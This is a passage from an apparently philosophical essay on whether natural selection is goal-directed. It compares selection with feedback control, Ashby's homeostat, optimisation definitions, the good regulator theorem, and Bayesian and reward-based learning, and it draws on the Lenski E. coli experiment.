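Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of counting only successes. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. His laboratory has since kept them in a liquid with a little glucose for food, freezing samples every 500 generations. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations all twelve were much fitter than their ancestor, grew faster and had larger cells. Mutations had often spread in the same genes in different populations, though rarely at exactly the same place.

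These populations all started from the same point, so their similarity shows that the result is repeatable but reveals little about plasticity. In a more useful follow-up, Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone and replaced the glucose with maltose. The clones' fitness on maltose differed greatly at first, but after 1,000 generations selection had largely removed the differences that their separate histories had produced.

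The same liquid contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. A bacterium that could use it would have a large supply to itself. One population evolved a very weak version of this ability by generation 31,500. Citrate users became the majority after generation 33,000, and the total population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that after 30 years this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved the ability.

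In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) traced the ability to use citrate in oxygen to a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive in oxygen. The duplication put a copy of it next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The new ability was barely useful at first, but further copies made it strong.

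This may have taken so long because the duplication was an extremely rare event that could have happened in any population at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations. To find out, the researchers revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. In these replays, 13 of the 270 clones produced 17 new citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) also reports no such mutants among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations.

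By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches that lived side by side, and a fourth had disappeared. The researchers could assign 205 of the replayed clones to a branch:

| Branch of the population | Clones replayed | Clones that produced a citrate user |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen after generation 15,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Branch 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Branch 2 | 97 | 2 |
| Branch 3, where the ability first evolved | 37 | 8 |

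The uneven results suggest that at least two earlier mutations mattered, one before the three branches separated and another in branch 3. Even in prepared clones, the final mutation was extremely rare.

This is a problem for the idea that an ecology directs a lineage from wherever it is. Citrate surrounded all twelve populations from the first day, but for 31,000 generations it had no steady effect on any of them. McShea can reply that a field affects only things able to respond to it, as a chemical gradient affects only bacteria that can sense the chemical. That's true, but a lineage's ability to respond depends on which variants it has. Selection could not favour an ability that no individual had, as in the Avida populations that never evolved EQU.

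### Gould's objection

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the history of life, it would turn out quite differently. He called this contingency. Sometimes he meant that the same starting point can lead to different results, and sometimes that a result depends on the particular events before it. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* shows both, since twelve initially identical populations diverged and the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations.

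Other biologists, notably Simon Conway Morris, point to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. The evidence is mixed. Blount describes how *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico separately evolved into similar sets of types, each suited to a particular way of life. But day geckos on Indian Ocean islands seem to have had similar opportunities and evolved a different range of types. Geerat Vermeij examined 78 major evolutionary innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23 tended to be older, so some may only look unique because the evidence of other origins has been lost.

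Shared ancestry seems to explain part of the convergence between lineages. In the experiments that Blount and colleagues reviewed in 2018, populations with similar histories often evolved similar solutions, and convergence became less likely as their histories diverged. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the aye-aye uses a long finger because it has no beak to modify.

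McShea replies that having a goal doesn't guarantee success. A turtle can die on the way to its beach, and his theory doesn't imply that mammals or people had to evolve. He adds that goals can be unspecific, as when someone wants to eat but doesn't want any particular dish.

This answers Gould, but it makes the test depend heavily on how we describe the end. All twelve bacterial populations reached "higher fitness in this liquid", but only one reached "using citrate in oxygen". As the description gets more detailed, the share of adapting lineages that look plastic falls from almost all to almost none. The rails are a stronger case than the bacteria's general rise in fitness because flightlessness is a specific result that could easily not have appeared.

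### The marble in the bowl

The marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl also passes both tests, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel worried that if such things counted, the concept would apply to nearly every process and so be useless.

He tried to exclude them by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau shows how hard this is. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band depends on gravity and on the temperature, which changes the band's length, but it still has no goal. If we require two independent forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. If we also require the forces to be coordinated, we exclude the pendulum but also the blood-water system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water and not to each other.

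Nagel's last version required the system's own structure to bring about the correction. A steam engine's speed governor meets this condition, because the engine's speed and the governor's arms are related only while they are connected. But the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl also depends on a structure, since the marble would not return if the bowl were broken.

McShea thinks that being goal-directed is a matter of degree, and he accepts the marble as a very simple case of it. He and a colleague have developed measures of how reliably something returns after a disturbance, and of how its success in finding a course depends on its distance from the goal.

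However, a marble does very well on these measures, because it returns to the bottom of the bowl more dependably than most animals reach their goals. To rank it below a turtle, we need another measure, and McShea suggests the complexity of the field or how specific the target is. He admits that nobody has worked out how to measure specificity, and that it isn't clear whether a more specific goal should count for more or for less. So treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree lets us include the marble, but doesn't yet explain why it seems so different from a turtle.

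### Heylighen's attractors

Francis Heylighen's stricter account deals with the marble more directly. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system tends to move, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system will get there. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, so the system needs a continuing flow of energy or material to stay there. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs no such flow, so its resting place isn't a goal on this account. A system with a goal also compensates for disturbances, as long as they don't push it out of the basin.

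Attractors describe the plants well. Thick down is an attractor while the beetles stay, and its basin includes every mix that contains some thick-downed plants. The population is also far from equilibrium, because sunlight keeps it going. After the fire, 5% of the plants still had thick down, so the population stayed inside the basin. A fire that killed every such plant would have pushed it out.

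But McShea reports that Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, a requirement that lineages meet poorly. Heylighen is describing networks of chemical reactions that organise and maintain themselves, which he treats as a model of the first living things. An organism does much to keep itself within its basin, whereas the beetles determine which kind of down the plant population returns to, and the attractor would disappear without them. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a stricter requirement, linking goals to an organism's maintenance of its own patterns of sensing and acting, which a lineage doesn't have.

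The two accounts therefore describe the plants' behaviour in the same way but differ on whether the source of the direction matters. McShea places that source outside the thing being directed in every case, including the turtle's, which makes the turtle and the lineage look more alike than they are. A turtle detects the magnetic field and changes how it swims, but a lineage of rails does not detect that predators are absent. The average rail changes because birds that put less energy into flight muscles leave more offspring.

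### Is it only a new name for natural selection?

Biologists already say that selection favoured flightlessness in the rails on Aldabra. McShea accepts that he is restating natural selection when he says that an ecological field directed the rails towards flightlessness. He wants to show that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed processes.

This restatement is somewhat useful because it directs attention to how long an ecology stays stable and how far a lineage can stray and still return, both of which biologists could measure. But it can't provide separate evidence that evolution has goals, because anyone who already thought the rails had no goal can accept every fact about the wind, the predators and the birds and still reject the label.

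Another objection is that species can't move towards anything because they aren't things in the way bacteria are. Flightless rails, for example, evolved without any individual bird losing its ability to fly. McShea cites the philosopher David Hull, who argued that species are individuals because they begin and end in time, and palaeontologists who modelled species as particles that can only split or go extinct. Other philosophers have challenged Hull, but McShea's argument doesn't depend on Hull being right. A population's average wing size can return to a value after a disturbance, just as a room's average temperature can, whether or not we call the population a thing. The objection matters more if someone claims that the species wanted smaller wings, since an average can't want anything.

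### Robust results without foresight

Passing the test shows that a lineage's end state doesn't depend on the details of how it got there. Without knowing which mutations will occur or in what order, a biologist can predict that rails on an island without predators will probably lose flight. We can't predict the outcome of a trend produced by chance in this way.

It doesn't follow that the lineage anticipates anything. Flightlessness is useful while an island has no predators but dangerous once they arrive, and the University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (2020) links it to the high extinction rates of island birds over the last 50,000 years. The bacteria didn't anticipate using citrate either. According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, using citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but early adaptation to glucose made it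 harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria live on acetate, made using citrate slightly beneficial again. Selection for using citrate couldn't have favoured these mutations, because no cell could yet use citrate when oxygen was present.

Passing the test also doesn't show that anything represents the end. A turtle swims towards a beach that already exists, but when the first rails colonised Aldabra, there was no flightless rail there for them to approach. There were only conditions in which the disadvantages of flying outweighed its benefits. McShea says that nothing in his theory supports the idea that intentions guide evolution, though he doesn't rule out in principle that a lineage might have some primitive form of intentionality.

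A lineage would also fail Dickinson's test for rats, which is whether they stop pressing a lever once the reward has lost its appeal. A lineage can't respond in advance to a change in how useful its traits are. If rats landed on Aldabra, selection wouldn't start to favour flight until flightless rails were already dying, and then only if some rails could still fly a little.

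## How selection differs from feedback control

Selection resembles a slow thermostat in some ways, but it works very differently and, unlike a thermostat, contains no target. Both respond only after something has gone wrong. A thermostat turns up the heating once a room is too cold, and when a new predator reaches an island of flightless birds, selection responds once birds are already dying. Both can also restore something after a disturbance without understanding what they are doing.

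### The parts of a thermostat

A feedback controller has four parts. In a thermostat, the reference value is the temperature someone has set, say 20°C. The sensor is a thermometer. The comparison subtracts the thermometer's reading from the reference value to give the error. The correcting action heats or cools the room by an amount that depends on the error. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action reduces the error that triggered it.

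Suppose that each minute a room loses 5% of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside, while the controller adds k degrees for every degree of error. Then

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ − 0.05(Tₙ − T_out) + k(20 − Tₙ)

where Tₙ is the room's temperature after n minutes and T_out is the temperature outside. If it is 10°C outside and k is 0.45, the room settles at 19°C. If the temperature outside then drops to 0°C, the room cools to 18°C, covering half the remaining distance each minute. It never reaches 20°C because this controller supplies heat only while there is an error. Raising k brings the room closer to 20°C, but too large a value makes the controller overcorrect. With k at 2.2, the room swings between too hot and too cold, and each swing is a quarter larger than the last.

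A test based only on persistence and plasticity would identify the first thermostat's goal as 19°C. Bedau raises this problem for behavioural tests in general, since a faulty system would count as aiming at whatever state it actually maintains. With a thermostat, we can look at the dial and see that the goal is 20°C. The replicator equation has no term that corresponds to this setting in the thermostat's equation.

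### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour governed by negative feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state and a desired one.

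The 1943 paper distinguishes machines that merely serve a purpose from machines that have one. A clock is useful and orderly, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun can be aimed, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose in this sense, because signals from the target steer it as it travels.

Another of their devices is an imaginary machine designed to run into a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it turns back harder, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses the light altogether. The same thing happens to the room when k is 2.2. They compare the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients' hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

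Feedback is a clear criterion, but it doesn't cover every case that seems purposeful. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for new signals to change the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. A torpedo fired into an empty sea raises the same difficulty as the salmon whose stream has dried up, because there is no target to send signals. McShea complains that cybernetics, the study of control that grew out of this work, concentrates on the mechanism and neglects the field that directs it.

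### A thermostat and a flask of bacteria

Suppose someone warms a flask of 100 million bacteria from 37°C to 42°C, and most of the cells begin to divide more slowly. One cell in a million already carries a mutation that helps it grow in the heat, so it leaves 1.2 descendants per generation for each one an ordinary cell leaves. After 76 generations, or just over three days if a generation takes an hour, the heat-tolerant cells are in the majority.

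| | Thermostat | Bacterial population |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reference value | The setting on the dial | None |
| Measured error | The setting minus the reading | None |
| What changes | One room, corrected again and again | Many cells, some of which replace others |
| Cost of a mistake | A room that is too hot or cold for a while | Cells that die or leave fewer descendants |
| Response to a new disturbance | Minutes | Days, or never if no suitable mutant exists |

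Selection has neither a stored target nor a measured error, and the lack of a measured error is the more important difference from feedback control. Some control systems also lack a stored target. The kidneys and muscles, for example, regulate the blood's water without storing the figure of 90%. The replicator equation does contain the difference between a variant's growth rate and the average, which looks a little like an error. But no cell calculates the average, which enters the equation only because the shares have to add up to one. Cutting the wire from the thermometer would stop a thermostat from correcting the room's temperature, but selection in the flask doesn't depend on any such signal.

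An error also has a direction, so the thermostat heats the room when it is too cold. Warming the flask, by contrast, doesn't direct mutation towards what would help the cells, and the useful mutants were there by chance.

The flask has one advantage over a controller. Fatal mistakes can kill millions of bacteria without ending the population, as long as some of the survivors can grow. A controller usually regulates only one system, so it must avoid destroying that system.

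Feedback control and selection also change different things. The thermostat changes the room's temperature to match its setting, while selection changes the bacteria, which come to grow better in a flask that stays at 42°C. At most, their growth rate has returned to normal. Individual bacteria also respond to heat much faster, making protective proteins within minutes of a rise in temperature. This response is a form of feedback control, so control and selection can operate in the same flask at the same time.

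### The homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that uses selection inside a controller. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he wanted to explain how animals learn useful behaviour. When a kitten first meets a fire, it may spit at it, sniff it or almost walk into it, but later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it.

Ashby's homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends out a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and the currents from all the units push on every magnet. The machine's settings determine the direction and strength of each push.

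With some settings, the homeostat is stable. If someone moves a magnet, the others respond and together they bring it back to the centre. With other settings, the pushes reinforce one another and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster. When a magnet has turned about 45°, a relay closes and a stepping switch gives that unit a new setting. If the new arrangement is also unstable, the switch steps again, and this continues until the magnets settle.

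Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, so the way one setting failed did not make the next one more likely to work. In a demonstration with a single unit, the first three settings failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby compared the homeostat's selection of settings to natural selection. Dead organisms can't breed, so successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones. Similarly, unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, so stable ones replace them. The homeostat's selection is an elimination test in Mattiussi and Floreano's sense, since each setting either passes or fails. The homeostat tries settings one after another, without copying the ones that work.

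The homeostat had a preset criterion for success, keeping its magnets within the 45° limit, but no preset arrangement for meeting it. A living thing also needs its limits in the right places. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain and whose mother had found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The injury didn't trigger the change in behaviour that pain would normally have produced.

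The homeostat would also do nothing to avoid a position that destroyed it, such as one where the magnets released a powerful spring, because it changes its settings only after something has gone wrong. It doesn't store old settings either, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it usually has to start again when the first returns. But when Ashby kept reversing one of the connections by hand, the machine went on changing its settings until it reached one that was stable both ways.

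The homeostat seems to change its behaviour spontaneously to someone who watches only its magnets, but someone who also watches its switches will see that it follows one fixed rule throughout. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby later argued that self-organisation does not really exist, because a self-organising system would have to change the rule that takes it from one state to the next.

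### Keeping the parts that work

Four units can find a stable arrangement fairly quickly, but a brain has far more parts. Ashby compared how long a search takes when all parts must succeed at once and when each part is kept once it works. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each with an even chance of being right whenever the machine resets it, and each attempt takes a second. If the machine resets everything until all 20 parts are right together, it will need 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about 12 days. If it works on one part at a time and keeps each one that is right, it will need about 40 seconds.

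With 40 parts, the first method takes about 35,000 years and the second takes 80 seconds. If the machine resets all the wrong parts together and leaves the right ones alone, it takes about seven seconds. The parts and their chances of success are the same in each case, so the time saved comes entirely from keeping partial successes.

Rewards for simpler functions similarly helped Avida populations evolve EQU. But a process can keep a working part only if that part makes a detectable difference before the others are right. Ashby's example of chewing shows why this is difficult. Whether a tongue movement is right or wrong depends on whether the teeth are opening or closing. He concluded that an adaptive system needs many variables that stay constant for some of the time, so that some parts can adapt without constantly upsetting the others.

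### Demski's distinction

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A selection process tries options one after another and evaluates each. In the standard case, every option remains available and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. Each turn affects where the missile can go next, and it can't return to the launcher to try a different route.

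The difference between selection and feedback control affects how we measure success. We can compare a selector's result with all the options it might have picked, as Peck and Waxman do when they count how many possible types are at least as fit as the one that evolved. To judge a feedback controller such as a guided missile, we have to ask where the missile would have gone without its guidance system. The answer depends on what we imagine in the system's place, so there is no single baseline.

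A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller because it has one game to win and every move affects the rest of that game, but it selects each move by examining many possible continuations. Unlike the homeostat, it can reject most of its bad options without trying them in the real game.

A gambler choosing among several slot machines with fixed odds is harder to classify. Every machine remains available, as in selection, but the gambler wins or loses money on every attempt, so Demski treats this as a control problem. An ideal selector can try bad options without penalty before finding a good one, but the gambler has to balance learning about the machines against losing money on them.

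By that standard, natural selection looks partly like control. It has no final round, and a population has to survive every generation. The side-blotched lizards also fail the condition that earlier choices don't affect the value of later ones, because a throat colour's success depends on which colours have recently spread. Demski nevertheless considers natural selection an obvious case of selection, and admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction. Demski also considers the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a process, and that some processes need both.

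The distinction is still useful for the flask, which contains actual variants that reproduce at different rates, whereas the thermostat doesn't generate variants and select among them. But the distinction doesn't imply that what happens along the way never affects selection, or that controllers never search.

### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's 2020 definition of optimisation is based on what a system does, whatever its mechanism. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone replaces the guess with a different number while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls don't meet the definition, since moving one ball during play usually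 changes where they all come to rest.

The thermostat and its room meet Flint's definition, and so does the warmed flask, as long as some heat-tolerant cells remain and the temperature stays the same. The definition therefore groups together processes that Demski separates. It resembles Heylighen's account of goals as attractors but doesn't require the system to stay far from equilibrium. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as a weak case. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes a stronger one, because the system can then recover from more kinds of disturbance.

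Flint also asks how easily a small change could give the system a different target. We can change a thermostat's target by turning a dial, but the flask has no dial, so we would have to change its conditions or the cells in it.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that has escaped, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimising system. A tree does count, even though no particular part of it does the optimising, because it can regrow after losing branches and may even sprout again from a stump. A metal bar is harder to classify. If one end is hot, the heat spreads until the whole bar has the same temperature, and this happens from almost any starting pattern. It is also unclear whether a program that solves an equation in a single step counts, because it finds the answer but has no gradual movement to disturb.

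The result also depends on what we include in the system. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, points out that when many starting states lead to the same end, the system loses information about its starting state. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so this information must have moved outside the system. Samengo says species seem to improve because we count the successful organisms and leave out the corpses. The heat-tolerant cells do spread in the flask, but if we also track every dead cell and all the waste heat, the final states no longer form such a small set.

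A reader commenting on Demski's post points out that a good search also doesn't guarantee a good result. A system may search carefully for the best plan using a wrong model of the world, then achieve nothing when it carries out the plan. Flint's definition is based on the result, so we can't use it to tell whether a successful system contains a model.

### Does a selector need a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby seemed to prove that successful regulation always requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose state is S, a regulator whose action is R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy of Z. The theorem states that the simplest of the most successful regulators obeys a rule

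R = h(S)

In other words, it always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

For example, suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot equally often. A regulator keeps a room at 20°C in mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it turns on the heating only half the time. When it doesn't, the room ends up at 10°C. The room is at 20°C five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always turned on the heating in cold weather, the entropy would be zero.

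The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. But if two actions have the same outcome, the regulator can choose between them at random without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex, so the theorem doesn't apply to every good regulator.

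The good regulator theorem also proves much less about models than its title suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes that a regulator that takes the same action in every state satisfies R = h(S), even though its action reveals nothing about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as successful, because the outcome would be perfectly predictable. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that are partly random.

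Conant and Ashby thought that correcting errors was a primitive way to regulate, because a controller that responds only to error has to let some error occur first. A cow's skin detects icy air, so its body can start producing heat before its blood cools. Selection has no such early warning, because the flask's population responds to heat only through differences in how the cells have already grown.

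*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information now and more later, and must make the best possible decision at the end while storing as little as it can. The later information determines which decision it faces, and the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in what it has learned could matter. Under these conditions, the regulator must store exactly the probabilities that its first information gives to the possible states of the system.

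Selection doesn't generally meet the conditions of Wentworth's theorem. Natural selection often fails to reach the best available result, and nothing in the flask minimises the information that the population stores. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that selection must contain a model, though it may apply to some of the organisms that selection produces.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The observer decides what counts as the agent, its environment and a good combined state of the two. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. For any state of the agent, the observer can then treat the environmental states paired with it in that set as the ones the agent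 "believes" are possible. These attributed beliefs change consistently with the agent's sensor readings, ruling out what each new reading excludes, although the agent may also forget things.

This theorem covers all good regulators because it allows trivial models. Even a doorstop has a model, but that model has only one state, so the doorstop's "belief" never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, so it is much more informative to interpret the detective as having a model. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who could reasonably have chosen a different goal or boundary.

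We can try the same interpretation on the flask. Suppose it goes through long warm and cool spells, and some cells of each type always survive. If we treat the mix of cells as the agent, a mostly heat-tolerant mix could stand for the "belief" that the flask is warm or has only recently cooled. This belief is more informative than the doorstop's because the mix changes with the temperature. The fit is only approximate, since the theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance, while births and deaths in a real flask are partly random. We also chose survival as the population's goal, and the cells would divide at the same rates if we had chosen extinction.

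## How selection compares with learning

If the mix of cells in a flask can represent a belief about the temperature, the population may be learning as the mix changes. Several mathematicians and biologists have made this comparison precise by showing that selection and some kinds of learning follow the same equations. But an equation describes only the quantities in it, so two processes can follow the same one and still differ in most other ways.

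### Plants as hypotheses

Bayes's rule is a way to revise the probabilities of several hypotheses when new evidence arrives. We multiply each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true). Then we divide each product by the total of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Harper matches the prior to a variant's current share of the population, the likelihood to its fitness, and the total to the population's average fitness.

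With this match, the three varieties of downy plant become three hypotheses about a coin. The plants' fitnesses are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. We can halve these to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 without changing the plants' shares, because only the ratios matter. Each hypothesis gives one of the halved numbers as the chance that the coin lands heads, and we start by thinking all three equally likely. After one head, their probabilities are 0.303, 0.333 and 0.364, the same as the plants' shares after one generation. After ten heads in a row, they are 0.102, 0.265 and 0.633, the same as the plants' shares after ten generations.

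A tail works like a year when thick down is a disadvantage. It multiplies the three probabilities by 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so it favours the fair coin. The statistician Cosma Shalizi compares updating to selection in a fluctuating environment where no new variants arise in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). He proved that, under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the highest long-run fitness, even if every hypothesis is false. If our coin really lands heads 70% of the time, all three hypotheses are wrong, but the closest, 0.60, still gains probability over the other two. The odds of 0.55 against it halve about every 27 tosses.

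False hypotheses can produce good predictions. One of Shalizi's examples is a process that produces 1s in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. Every hypothesis in his set allows a single 1 between two 0s, which never happens. Someone who uses Bayes's rule to update their confidence in these hypotheses will always be wrong about whether it can happen, yet their predictions of the next symbol approach the correct ones. So a system can follow Bayes's rule perfectly without reaching a true account of its surroundings.

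A reasoner can also use probabilities to average the hypotheses into a single prediction. Shalizi notes that, by the usual measures of error, this prediction is at least as good as the hypotheses are on average. The plants' traits are not averaged in this way according to their shares of the population. Even if most of the field has thick down, beetles still ruin the fruit of a plant with thin down.

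### Where the match with Bayes's rule fails

Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but this doesn't mean that everything that follows the equation is updating beliefs. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, stresses this point, because the equation describes any set of things that grow in proportion to their size and whose shares add up to one. Three savings accounts that start with equal balances and pay no interest, 10% and 20% would have the same shares of the total each year as the downy plants, but the accounts would not be learning about interest rates.

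The replicator equation is also broader than Bayes's rule. Harper points out that a variant's fitness may depend on the whole population, while the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable its rivals are. An orange-throated lizard does worse as yellow-throated lizards become common, but a hypothesis about a coin predicts the next toss just as well when people come to favour a different hypothesis.

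The match between selection and Bayes's rule can fail, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) treats each strategy as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do. For the match to hold, a strategy's payoff against each move must act as the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to that move. But defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating whichever move the opponent makes, so the "defect" hypothesis would have to give both moves a higher probability than the "cooperate" hypothesis does. This is impossible because each hypothesis's two probabilities must add up to one. The paper also shows that a different, logarithmic payoff rule fits Bayes's rule in every game. Under that rule, players in the prisoner's dilemma end up cooperating, so it doesn't describe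 the population in which defectors took over.

Iacovacci adds that the match requires an infinite population and no mutation. Real populations are finite, so some variants spread by luck, and most molecular change in evolution isn't adaptive. Mutation also changes the equation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection with mutation matches prediction in a hidden Markov model, where what we are guessing can change between observations. Suppose somebody occasionally swapped our coin for another. After each toss we would update as before, then shift some probability between the hypotheses to allow for a swap. Mutation shifts the plants' shares in the same way.

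This affects how much of the past a population retains. Without mutation, and with fitnesses that don't depend on the shares, the order of events makes no difference, so ten generations with beetles followed by ten in which thick down is a burden leave the same shares as the reverse. With mutation, recent generations have more influence, and in many such models the influence of earlier ones fades exponentially. Akyıldız therefore thinks evolution works more like a tracking algorithm than a learning one. This seems right for the plants, whose only record of earlier beetles is the present mix of down. An animal that learns can remember a place it hasn't visited for years, but a population loses a trait that has stopped being useful unless something else preserves it.

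Selection and Bayes's rule share one serious limit. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as thick down can't return after a fire has killed every plant that has it. A scientist whose hypotheses all fail can think of another one, but neither equation includes a step for adding new possibilities.

### Mutations as experiments

Iacovacci thinks evolution resembles an experiment more than it resembles updating. In a medical trial, researchers compare patients who received a drug with similar patients who didn't. When a plant produces a mutant seedling, the parent can serve as the untreated patient and the seedling as the treated one, since they share nearly all their genes and live in the same field. The difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. Mutations in single letters of DNA also arise roughly independently of whether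 they help, much as a trial assigns patients to treatment at random.

He uses this idea to interpret the second term of the Price equation. If fitnesses stay constant, the change in mean fitness is

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

where τ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes among the offspring of a given type of parent. The first term is the familiar variance rule.

Suppose that 1% of the offspring of thick-downed plants have thin down. For thick-downed parents, τ is 0.01 × (1.0 − 1.2), or −0.002, and for the others it is zero. If the types start out equally common, selection adds about 0.0061 to mean fitness in the first generation and mutation subtracts about 0.0007. As thick down spreads, fitness varies less among the plants, so selection adds less. Medium down eventually disappears, and the effects of selection and mutation cancel when 94% of the plants have thick down and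 6% have thin.

This account includes the new variants that the match with Bayes's rule leaves out, but it applies only under narrow conditions. It assumes that one individual's mutation doesn't affect the fitness of others. Frequency-dependent selection breaks that assumption, although Iacovacci shows that the equation still holds approximately when the dependence is weak. The equation also assumes an infinite population, in which luck averages out. In a finite population, if a mutant plant leaves 1.1 surviving offspring on average while other plants leave one, ordinary random variation in the number of offspring still causes the mutant's line to die out about five times in six.

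A biologist could measure the effects of mutations by comparing matched parents and offspring. Calling evolution itself causal inference is less convincing, because nothing in the organisms' environment makes that comparison. For example, beetles damage or spare a seedling's fruit regardless of how its parent fared.

### Learning from reward

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. At first the cats clawed at everything and tried to squeeze out, and made the right movement by accident. Over many trials they gradually stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike summed this up in his law of effect, which states that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where that response has led to satisfaction.

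A simple version of this law leads to the replicator equation. Suppose an animal takes action i with probability xᵢ and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. The probability of that action rises by r(1 − xᵢ), and every other probability is multiplied by 1 − r. The other probabilities add up to 1 − xᵢ, so together they fall by r(1 − xᵢ), which keeps the total at 1.

To find the average change in xᵢ, we have to count every action the animal might take. It takes action i with probability xᵢ and receives a mean reward of mᵢ, which adds xᵢmᵢ(1 − xᵢ). It takes some other action j with probability xⱼ, which lowers xᵢ by mⱼxᵢ on average. Adding these up gives

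E(Δxᵢ) = xᵢmᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − xᵢ Σ xⱼmⱼ = xᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)

where the sum covers every action except i, and m̄ is the average reward over all the actions, including i. This has the same form as the continuous replicator equation, with probability in place of share and mean reward in place of fitness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit the economists Börgers and Sarin, and later Sato and Crutchfield, with connecting the equation to trial-and-error learning.

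For example, suppose a pigeon pecks equally often at three keys that give rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If it pecks the third key, the probability of pecking that key next rises from 0.333 to 0.467. If it pecks the second, the third key's probability falls to 0.3, and if it pecks the first, nothing changes. On average, the third key's probability becomes 0.367, an increase of 1/3 × (0.2 − 0.1).

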